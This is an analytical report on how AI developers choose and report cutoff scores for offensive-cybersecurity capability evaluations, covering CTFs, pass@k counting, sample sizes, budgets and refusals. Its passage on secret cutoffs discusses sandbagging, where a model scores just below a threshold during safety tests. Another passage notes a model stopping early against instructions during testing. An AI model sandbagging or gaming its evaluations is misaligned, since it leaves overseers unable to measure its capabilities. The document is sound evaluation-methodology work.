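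An error of that size is plausible. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, gives an example from AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, while the older Sonnet 3.6 had scored 0.51 in earlier tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap is far larger than the difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

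The starting estimate matters too. A developer might raise it from 20% to 50% as models improve. The chance that a model below the low cutoff has the capability would then rise from 2% to 8%, even with the same test and cutoff.

OpenAI's canary thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are low cutoffs in this sense. Anthropic has reasoned about CTF challenges in the same way. In a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic argues that models without these skills are unlikely to run operations alone or to help experts much, and calls consistent success "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, sets a much lower cutoff. One of its conditions for skipping further measures is that a model scores well below both human experts and the best models of early 2024 on tests that are inexpensive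 to run. Few leading models could meet that condition now, but it suits a small developer because a model that does is very unlikely to be dangerous.

### Human skill tiers

The simplest way to give a cutoff meaning is to tie it to a level of human skill, as OpenAI does when it reports scores on professional-tier challenges. But one in-house expert judged which tier each challenge belongs in, and another might have sorted them differently. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can't run OpenAI's or the UK institute's tiered sets, because neither is open. Outsiders therefore can't check the tier labels.

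Even if the challenges are correctly labeled as professional level, the label doesn't determine what percentage to require. A human professional wouldn't solve all of them, particularly those outside their specialty. If typical professionals solved 40% of OpenAI's set under the same conditions, a model at 60% would already be ahead of them, and a cutoff of 80% would be very late. If they solved 90%, the same cutoff would be cautious. OpenAI has a human comparison of this kind for one of its biology tests but has published none for professional CTFs.

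Irregular sorts tasks into difficulty tiers using its own scoring framework, SOLVE. Tasks in the hard tier are meant for people with advanced or expert security skills and require chaining several flaws together. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on this tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These scores are averages over different models and test setups, so they don't show how fast any single model improved. But a developer that chose a 50% cutoff in the spring, thinking it was far off, would have had about half a year before scores passed it.

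A skill tier also describes who could solve a challenge without AI, but for thresholds about uplift it is more useful to know who can solve it with the model. RAND, an American research institute, gave novices and people with technical backgrounds eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and they still found the harder CTF challenges very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these challenges with AI agents, which anyone who can install Claude Code can use. The challenges still belong in the same tier, but the tier no longer shows who can solve them.

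### Human solving times

Measured solve times involve less guesswork than difficulty labels. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from 40 challenges used in four competitions and rated each by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

In 2024, first solve time predicted AI models' results very well. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, which succeeded in most attempts at challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes and solved none with a longer time unless they had step-by-step guidance. A developer could therefore have defined a cutoff by time, such as when a model reliably solves challenges that take the best human teams an hour. This would have been easier to interpret than a percentage of challenges solved, which depends on how many easy challenges the set contains.

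The fastest team's time is an odd yardstick, though. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the quickest human team at the 2025 ASIS CTF qualifier solved a cryptography challenge called Empties in 25 minutes, while the median team took 5 hours and 52 minutes. GPT-5 took 35 minutes. The same challenge therefore counts as a short task or most of a working day, depending on which human time is used. The median may overstate the time teams spent on the challenge, because the clock started when the organisers published it and kept running while teams worked on other things.

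A challenge can also take people a long time because it is tedious or depends on an obscure fact, and neither is much of an obstacle to a model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a model from Meta, notes that Cybench's difficulty labels do not always match how AI models perform. AISI found the same with its own tasks, where models fail at some that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

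AISI still prefers human completion times to the alternatives because they are more objective, but it has only a few timings for its six longest tasks. Those tasks matter most for a cutoff because the best models already solve nearly all the shorter ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate study by Lyptus Research, which drew on ten professional security experts and estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex have a 50% chance of solving tasks that take an expert about three hours. Requiring 80% reliability would give a shorter time for the same models, so a cutoff in hours also has to specify the success rate.

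### Places in live competitions

Testers can also enter a model in a competition and see how many people it beats. Anthropic entered Claude in seven during 2025, partly because the challenges are new, so the model can't have seen the answers in training, and because the opponents range from school pupils to professionals. It also reasoned that a contest of a few days leaves no time to improve the model, which makes the result more trustworthy. The table shows Claude's results in the five CTFs but leaves out the other two contests, which were about defending networks. It also shows the results of GPT-5, which Reworr and colleagues entered in three events for Palisade Research.

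| Competition in 2025 | Model | Place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for high school students | Claude | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans | Claude | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| PlaidCTF | Claude | – | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier | Claude | – | 0 |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | Claude | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | GPT-5 | 43rd of 518 | – |
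| CorCTF | GPT-5 | 49th of 474 | – |
| ASIS CTF qualifier | GPT-5 | 25th of 368 | – |

These results show a large advance within one year, but the placements are hard to interpret. At the ASIS qualifier, GPT-5 beat 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, or 97% of the 715 that registered. It finished just behind a team ranked third in the world, but that team came 24th, so it was presumably not at full strength. GPT-5 also had some help, since Reworr and colleagues sometimes pasted the challenges into ChatGPT by hand and showed it the error message when a solution failed.

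Speed also affects rankings. In the Hack The Box event, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it came 30th. It would have come 22nd if it had started on time. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in two days and fell to 39th. It would have met a top-10% cutoff after the first hour but missed it at the end.

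In November 2025, Hack The Box ran a cleaner comparison called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one. Across the whole field, the AI teams, which had human overseers, solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Among the top 5% of teams, that advantage shrank to 1.69 times. The best human team finished all 36, while the best AI team finished 32. The model's lead over humans therefore depends heavily on which humans a developer compares it with.

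It has since become hard to find a field of only human competitors to compare models with. At Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, though the organisers had also changed the challenges. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that ran several models in parallel, using a small one for easy challenges and a slower one for hard ones, with another model passing hints between them. Include Security wrote in April, before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on AISI's Expert tasks, that models still couldn't solve most challenges at the hardest events, such as DEF CON, by themselves.

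If a developer had set a cutoff at the top 10% of a competition in early 2025, a model with unchanged skill could now fall below it because its opponents have better AI. Some organisers have responded by banning language models. The Swiss university EPFL (2026) banned them from the final of its LakeCTF, but only ten teams competed, which is too few for a useful scale.

### Past attacks and experts' estimates

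Comparing a model with humans shows how skilled it is, but not whether that much skill is dangerous. To judge this, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both studied past attacks. OpenAI derived three necessary skills from severe incidents, and Google DeepMind worked out which stages had taken attackers the most resources. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of analysis and suggests starting with catastrophes such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya.

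Past attacks are a good guide to what to test, but they don't provide a cutoff score. The record of an attack shows that somebody found and exploited a flaw, not what share of a challenge set that person would have solved. Past attackers were also humans with limited time. A model that is mediocre at finding flaws but can try a hundred thousand targets may do harm in a way not seen in past incidents.

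Another approach is to ask experts to estimate risk directly from task difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed security experts five Cybench challenges of increasing difficulty. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the chance that a crime group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The chance without AI was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. In principle, a developer could decide how much risk it will accept and set the cutoff at the difficulty where the estimated risk reaches that limit. But the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. For a challenge with a first solve time of 42 minutes,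 the four people in one group gave final estimates of 35% to 45%, while the three in the other gave 27% or 28%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that CTF challenges are too tidy to be strong evidence about real malware. With a limit of 40%, most of the first group would have put the cutoff at or below this challenge, and the second group would have put it well above. Only seven people completed the exercise, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

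### Other models and room for progress

Another approach is to compare a model with those already available, as was done for Meta's Code World Model. It solved 25% of Cybench, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while the other models solved between 17% and 27%. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, releasing it should add little risk. Developers can make this comparison without knowing what any score means in human terms.

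*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that developers who compare each new model with earlier AI can come to accept risks they would have rejected at the start, because the baseline moves. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so none appears to cross the threshold. METR's template partly avoids this by fixing the baseline at the best models of early 2024.

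Developers also have to allow for progress between tests, and Google does this by leaving a margin below its critical level. The right size for the margin depends on how fast models improve. This approach also assumes that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself arrives, a premise discussed in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

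How low the cutoff should be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and that a developer tests every six months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the cutoff should be no higher than 4.8 hours. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the factor is 2.4 and the cutoff falls to 3.3 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even 3.3 hours might have been too high.

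A margin in percentage points is riskier still, because scores on a fixed set can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. OpenAI's CTF score rose from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025. A 20-point margin, as in Google's hypothetical example, would have disappeared between one model and the next.

### The dispute over undisclosed cutoffs

Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used their cyber results to argue that their models were safe without saying what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models could not do well enough on professional CTFs, yet deep research had scored 70%. Stein-Perlman described this as a score without internet access, but OpenAI reported 70% with browsing and 47% without. The objection holds for either number, since OpenAI had not said what would count as doing well enough.

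Anthropic was vaguer about Claude Opus 4. It reported that the model had solved one easy network challenge and one of three medium ones, and had done "generally" better than its predecessor on three cyber ranges, two of which the predecessor had already passed. Stein-Perlman found Google's results low enough to support Google's conclusion, but Google hadn't given its cutoffs either.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that regulators and companies use in aviation and nuclear power. It adds that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises developers for often leaving it unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker, a difference that would change where the cutoff belongs.

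Developers have since become more open about their reasoning, though less so about their numbers:

- OpenAI now explains how it uses each test, but it has not published its CTF cutoff. Its framework promises to disclose the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category and the reasons for a release, but doesn't mention cutoffs, and it allows the company to redact details to protect safety or intellectual property.
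- Google gave Gemini 3 Pro's results and its reasoning, but not the score that triggers an alert.
- Anthropic had no fixed cyber score to publish as of January 2026.
- Amazon published an account of Nova 2.0 Lite's cyber tests, also without a numerical cutoff. Stein-Perlman had criticised it for sharing no results for earlier Nova models.
- Meta drew the same criticism over Llama 4. The Code World Model report now gives a Cybench score for one version, Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 7 of 40 challenges, and it compares models with one another.

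If a cutoff is secret, the developer could also have chosen it after seeing the score. OpenAI says in its framework that it sets its cutoffs in advance, and there is no evidence that it has done otherwise for CTFs, but outsiders can't verify this. Google openly allows its staff to move an alert threshold that a model has already reached. Stein-Perlman gives a less open example from biology. Anthropic had said that one set of questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Its report on the Claude 4 models described the models as below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

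One reason to keep a cutoff secret is that AI developers may game it if they know it. This is a good argument when a government sets the cutoff, as in the classified American process. It is much weaker when a company sets its own, because the company already knows the number and secrecy hides it only from outsiders who might notice the gaming.

The model itself might also game a test. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging" as an area for research. A model sandbags when it performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If a published cutoff ended up in training data, a future model might use it to score just below the threshold. But a model could also hide its abilities by doing badly without that information, so keeping the cutoff secret offers limited protection here as well.

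A better objection is that a published cutoff can seem more precise than it is. A figure such as 80% looks like a boundary between safe and dangerous, even if the developer chose it because it was a round number. Publishing it could also commit the developer to a poor test, or encourage readers to ignore other evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models that convert scores on Cybench and another benchmark into expected harm. They advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagreed. The same reasoning applies to cutoffs. If OpenAI published its CTF figure with an explanation and a warning about how rough it was, critics could argue about whether it was too high, which they can't do now.

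Stein-Perlman asks developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but does not ask them to commit to a binding cutoff. A developer that wanted to keep its cutoff private during testing could give it to an outside evaluator beforehand and publish it with the results. This would prove that the cutoff was set before the score was known, although it could still be too high or too low.

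## How do the rules for adding up results change the decision?

A CTF test records whether a model succeeded or failed on each attempt at each challenge. Testers reduce these results to a score, then combine the scores from several tests into a finding. There are several reasonable ways to do each step, and the choice can determine whether a model falls above or below a given cutoff.

### Counting attempts

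Suppose a model attempts a challenge n times and succeeds c times. The standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Testers calculate pass@k for each challenge, then average the results.

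OpenAI runs 16 attempts and reports pass@12. If a model succeeds once in 16 attempts, 455 of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts miss that success, so pass@12 is 75%, while pass@1 is only 6.25%. A second success raises pass@12 to 95%, and a third raises it to 99.3%. A model that solves a challenge 4 times in 16 therefore scores almost the same as one that solves it every time.

The estimate for any single challenge is rough. A model with a true success rate of one in 16 would solve the challenge within 12 attempts about 54% of the time. But the formula gives 0% if none of the 16 attempts succeeds and at least 75% if any does. These errors tend to cancel over many challenges, but much less over ten or twenty.

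The table shows an invented model's results on ten challenges.

| Challenges | Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 | Any success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 1 | 6.25% | 75% | 100% |
| Two | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten | – | 42.5% | 70% | 80% |

If the cutoff were 60%, the model would be well below it under pass@1 and well above it under either of the other rules.

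OpenAI writes that it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which is ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI tries several settings and applies the formula to the best batch of 16, or that it picks the best 12 of the 16 attempts. Under the second reading, a single success would be enough to score 100% on a challenge, and the invented model would score 80% overall.

Two published scores support the first reading. OpenAI's appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, gives pass@12 scores of 88.23% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 81.32% for mini. If OpenAI picked the best 12 attempts, each challenge would count as either solved or unsolved, and each score would be a whole number of challenges divided by the same total. No total up to 200 produces both percentages. The standard formula can produce them because it gives fractional credit. This reasoning would fail if the two models had attempted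 different challenges, for example because some runs crashed.

### Matching the rule to the attack

An attacker looking for a new flaw in a web browser can download the browser and let a model work on it in private. Nobody notices the failed attempts, and the attacker can usually tell when an exploit works. For this attacker, pass@12 may even be too strict, because they could try a hundred times, limited mainly by money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at around $10, even with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that price, a challenge that a model solves once in 16 attempts costs about $160 to solve, even though a pass@1 of 6.25% makes the model look nearly harmless.

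An intruder inside a monitored network may get only one try, so pass@1 suits this case better. But it can still overstate a model's chance of completing a long operation. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack only about 35% of the time.

OpenAI uses both rules, pass@12 for CTF challenges and pass@1 for CVE-Bench, which it uses to test consistency. OpenAI says consistency matters because it affects the cost of each discovery and may help an attacker avoid systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

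The two ways of counting can give very different impressions of a real model. OpenAI's system cards report results both ways for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. The last two rows come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
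| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11% | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 (90%) |

With a 50% cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol would cross the threshold under one rule, but only GPT-6 Astra would cross it under the other. Anyone who saw only the averages might also have missed that GPT-5.4 Thinking could already complete nearly half of these attacks on a good run.

### One success in sixteen on the Cyber Range

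OpenAI scores its Cyber Range more generously than its CTF challenges, because a single success in 16 trials passes a scenario. The table shows how often a model would pass a scenario at different per-trial success rates, assuming independent trials.

| Success rate per trial | Chance of passing the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

If one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, a model that fails nine out of ten attempts will usually pass. This makes the rule useful for early warning, but a pass is a poor guide to how the model would do against defenders who react to failed attempts. A fail isn't conclusive either, because a model with a 17% success rate would still fail all 16 trials about one time in 20.

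The rule also makes scenario-by-scenario comparisons unstable. If two models each succeed in 5% of trials on a scenario, one would pass and the other would fail about half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two scenarios, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, that the newer GPT-5.2-Codex failed. The newer model may have been worse at them, or both models may solve them only occasionally.

Scenarios that a model never attempted raise another problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score fell twice as OpenAI added scenarios:

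- In OpenAI's first table for the model, it passed 6 of 9 scenarios, or 67%.
- A week later, OpenAI had added two scenarios. The model passed one of them, which made 7 of 11, or 63.6%.
- In February 2026, OpenAI gave its score as 47%. The table has seven passes, four fails and a dash for each of four new scenarios. Since 7 of 15 is 47%, OpenAI counted the dashes as failures.

The model did not get worse between the second score and the third. If it had attempted the four new scenarios and passed them all, it would have scored 73%, the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI treated as High. It probably would not have passed them all, because GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four. The February figure also did not affect any decision, because OpenAI had already released the model. But when the purpose is to rule out a danger, an untested scenario should not count as evidence of safety. OpenAI could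 have scored the model only on the 11 scenarios it attempted, or reported the full range from 47% to 73%.

### What small samples can show

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. If the 15 were a random sample from a large pool of similar scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate across that pool would be 55% to 93% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% to 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.) The two intervals overlap from 55% to 75%, so a cutoff of 70% would fall inside both.

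Because both models faced the same scenarios, the ones where their results differed are more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time. The scenario that only GPT-5.2-Codex passed was Leaked Token, which it solved through an unintended route that OpenAI later closed. Without Leaked Token, the split is five to zero, and equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. This is fair but not overwhelming evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was better.

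The CVE-Bench difference between 90% and 87% is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about one of the 34 tasks. Treating the tasks as the sample gives confidence intervals of roughly 76% to 96% and 72% to 95%. Running each task three times gives less information than running three times as many tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. A tester would need roughly 1,800 separate tasks per model to reliably tell a true rate of 87% from one of 90%.

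OpenAI decided that GPT-5.4 Thinking met the CVE-Bench threshold and that GPT-5.2-Codex missed it, even though GPT-5.4 Thinking's reported score is slightly lower. OpenAI's appendix on GPT-5.4 mini gives GPT-5.4 Thinking 86.27%, or 88 successes in 102 runs, while GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% corresponds to 89. No fixed cutoff could produce both decisions from these scores. OpenAI may have lowered the cutoff, the appendix may report a later run than the one OpenAI used for its decision, or OpenAI may judge consistency by more than the score.

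GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 85 CVE-Bench runs (83.33%), only three fewer than a model that got the High safeguards. OpenAI rated mini below High, so it did not get them. Mini also scored about 7 points lower on CTF challenges. The appendix has no Cyber Range result for mini, so the two published scores don't show which test, if any, determined its rating.

AISI deals with small samples by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then does the same with the runs within each task, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 1,000 times and publishes the spread, which reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. A developer could resample its own results in the same way and report how often the score crosses its cutoff. A model that crossed in 55% of the samples would need more testing or a cautious decision, whichever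 side of the cutoff its actual score fell on.

### Combining several tests

A developer with several tests also needs a rule for combining the results. It can treat a model as dangerous only if the model passes every test, treat one pass as enough, or average the scores.

Suppose a developer has three independent tests with low cutoffs. A model with the dangerous capability passes each test 95% of the time, and a model without it passes each one 40% of the time.

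| Rule for flagging a model | Capable models flagged | Incapable models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one particular test | 95% | 40% |
| Passes all three | 86% | 6% |
| Passes at least two | 99% | 35% |
| Passes any one | 99.99% | 78% |

Requiring a model to pass all three tests greatly reduces false alarms, but it misses 14% of capable models, nearly three times as many as a single test does. To reduce the misses to 5%, the developer would have to lower the cutoffs until a capable model passed each test 98.3% of the time. Requiring a model to pass any two tests produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test, provided the tests are independent.

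In practice the three tests aren't fully independent, because poor elicitation can make a model fail all of them at once. The all-must-pass rule would miss 15% of capable models if the failures never coincided and only 5% if they always did, but in that second case the extra tests would add no information.

OpenAI's rule is that a model must pass all three of its High tests, because OpenAI found that past severe attacks had needed all three skills. But in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI explained that a model meets the definition of High if it can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that was excellent at writing such exploits but poor at navigating networks could therefore meet the definition and still fail the Cyber Range.

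In the past attacks, people supplied all three skills, and they could supply whichever one a model lacks. Requiring a model to have all three is therefore easier to defend when it works alone than when it assists a capable team.

For the Critical level, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a less mechanical judgment. OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert-led tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold, although it had succeeded on only 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's internal test of breaking out of restricted software environments. A model can meet the Critical definition in either of two ways, and strong evidence for one could outweigh a middling score elsewhere. Astra might not have received the rating under a rule requiring high scores on every test.

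Averaging works best when the tests all measure the same skill. When they measure different skills, a high score on one can hide a low score on another. A model that scores 95% on CTF challenges, 95% on CVE-Bench and 20% on a cyber range averages 70%, the same as a model that scores 70% on all three. Yet the first may be more useful to a skilled attacker, and the second may be more dangerous when acting on its own.

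### Pooling tiers and categories

Pooling every challenge into one score gives the most weight to the tier with the most challenges, which is rarely the hardest. AISI's 70-task subset has 8 Expert tasks. A model that solves all 43 tasks in the two lowest tiers, 15 of the 19 Practitioner tasks and none of the Expert ones would score 58 out of 70, or 83%. If its successor also solved half of the Expert tasks, the score would rise only to 89%, even though the new model could do work that usually requires a human with more than ten years of experience.

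OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the Elite tier. If a later model solved all seven and was otherwise the same as Astra, its pooled score would rise only from 38% to 41%. A developer watching the pooled score could easily dismiss that as noise.

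A developer can avoid this by giving each tier its own cutoff, or by averaging the tiers so that each counts equally. Both methods make the result depend more on a few hard challenges. With seven Elite challenges, solving one more would raise that tier's score by about 14 percentage points, so the developer would need more hard challenges to get a stable score.

Pooling can also hide a weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 52% on evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It scored 100% in the other two categories, network attacks and vulnerability research, so its simple average across the three was 84%. Someone worried about attacks on closely monitored networks would learn more from the 52% than from the average.

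### Partial credit and unintended solutions

A model normally gets credit only for capturing a flag, but some testers also give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, tracks 16 abilities that lead up to running the attacker's own code. OpenAI combines the abilities a model shows across five attempts. If one attempt shows four of the 16 and another shows four different ones, the model gets credit for eight, or 50%, though each attempt alone reached only 25%. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. OpenAI made small changes to the metric and its test infrastructure between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It says these changes raised scores slightly, which would make a fixed cutoff easier to reach.

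When credit depends on more than a fixed string, testers also need a reliable judge. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on ten CTF challenges and scored how many checkpoints they completed. One model summarised each attempt and another judged the summary. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge, agreement with human raters was 0.71 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries and −0.33 when Grok wrote them. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The same judge therefore worked reasonably well with one summariser and worse than chance with the other.

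Testers also disagree about unintended solutions. Google counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts as solves, and OpenAI passed GPT-5.2-Codex on Leaked Token even though it took an unintended route. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the Astra card, counts a solve only if the model recovers the flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. This rule is better for measuring a specific skill, but it can understate danger, since a real attacker would be willing to use a different flaw.

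### Budget

Scores also depend on the token budget. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last, so a tester rarely reaches a natural stopping point.

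AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI proposes using the budget where it is lowest as a guide to how much testing is worth paying for. That is sensible for a tester with limited funds, but a state or a rich criminal group might spend well beyond that budget for a valuable exploit.

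A tester can use a large token budget for one long attempt or split it among many short ones, and the choice can change the result. For example, 48 million tokens allow one long attempt or 12 attempts of 4 million each. If a challenge takes at least 10 million tokens to solve, all 12 short attempts will fail and pass@12 will be zero, even if the model could solve it in one long attempt. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human needs, so a tight cap on tokens per attempt first rules out the tasks that take humans longest.

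Other researchers have begun using similarly large token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount on standard benchmarks. It also lets them submit up to 999 answers within an attempt. A model can't realistically guess a long flag, so the extra submissions matter less in a CTF test than in a multiple-choice test, where they would be far too generous.

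In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 76.1% with a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. If the threshold were 80%, raising the limit by $1.30 per attempt would have put the model over it. GPT-5.5 gained much less from the higher limit because it had already completed most of its successful attempts cheaply.

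There is also evidence that budget can matter very little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that most of the test settings it varied had no substantial effect on success, and that the choice of benchmark mattered most. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but a much larger budget barely improved its score, so running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model was close to succeeding. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* similarly found that the models using the most tokens were not reliably the most successful.

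These findings are compatible with AISI's. AISI writes that many models used to level off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, and that this began to change with the models of November 2025. Even a large budget may not help a weak model, so testers have to measure the effect of a larger budget for each new model. OpenAI reports that when CAISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was still finding new results after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work.

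### Tools and agent software

Software around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 percentage points lower on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI judged the two about equally capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI linked the gap to the Codex model's use of compaction. Kassianik and colleagues also cite earlier research in which access to an interactive debugger substantially helped agents find flaws.

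GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 73% on Irregular's evasion challenges in December 2025 and 53% two months later, when Irregular tested it again for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular used only part of its challenge suite in the later test, and that change may account for much of the difference. The model would have been above a 60% cutoff in the first test and below it in the second.

A simple average of the three categories puts GPT-5.2 Thinking at 78% and GPT-5.3-Codex at 70%, although OpenAI treated only GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool and the older models in Irregular's own agent software. This difference may account for some of the gap, so the averages can't show which model was better at hacking.

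Irregular also had to decide when an attempt was over. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes stopped early or requested hints, against its instructions. OpenAI reports that Irregular then made the model continue in the same session. This is good elicitation because an attacker could do the same, but a tester who counted those stops as failures would have measured a lower success rate.

### Counting refusals

Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures but also reported the number of refusals, so readers can calculate the scores under other rules. Each model made 117 attempts.

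| Model | Refusals | Counted as failures | Left out | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 66% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | – | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the challenge in all 11 of the attempts it did not refuse, but under the first rule it looks far less capable than Terra, a smaller model in the same family. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused every time before using any tools, so its 0% solve rate doesn't measure its hacking skill. Kassianik and colleagues note that this score is a result of the safeguards.

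The other two rules also have faults. Leaving refusals out works only if the model refuses at random, but it may be more willing to attempt easy or innocent-looking challenges. Counting refusals as successes credits the model with solving challenges it might have failed. The software Kassianik and colleagues used also identifies some refusals by looking for phrases of apology or inability, so it could mistake an admission of failure for a refusal.

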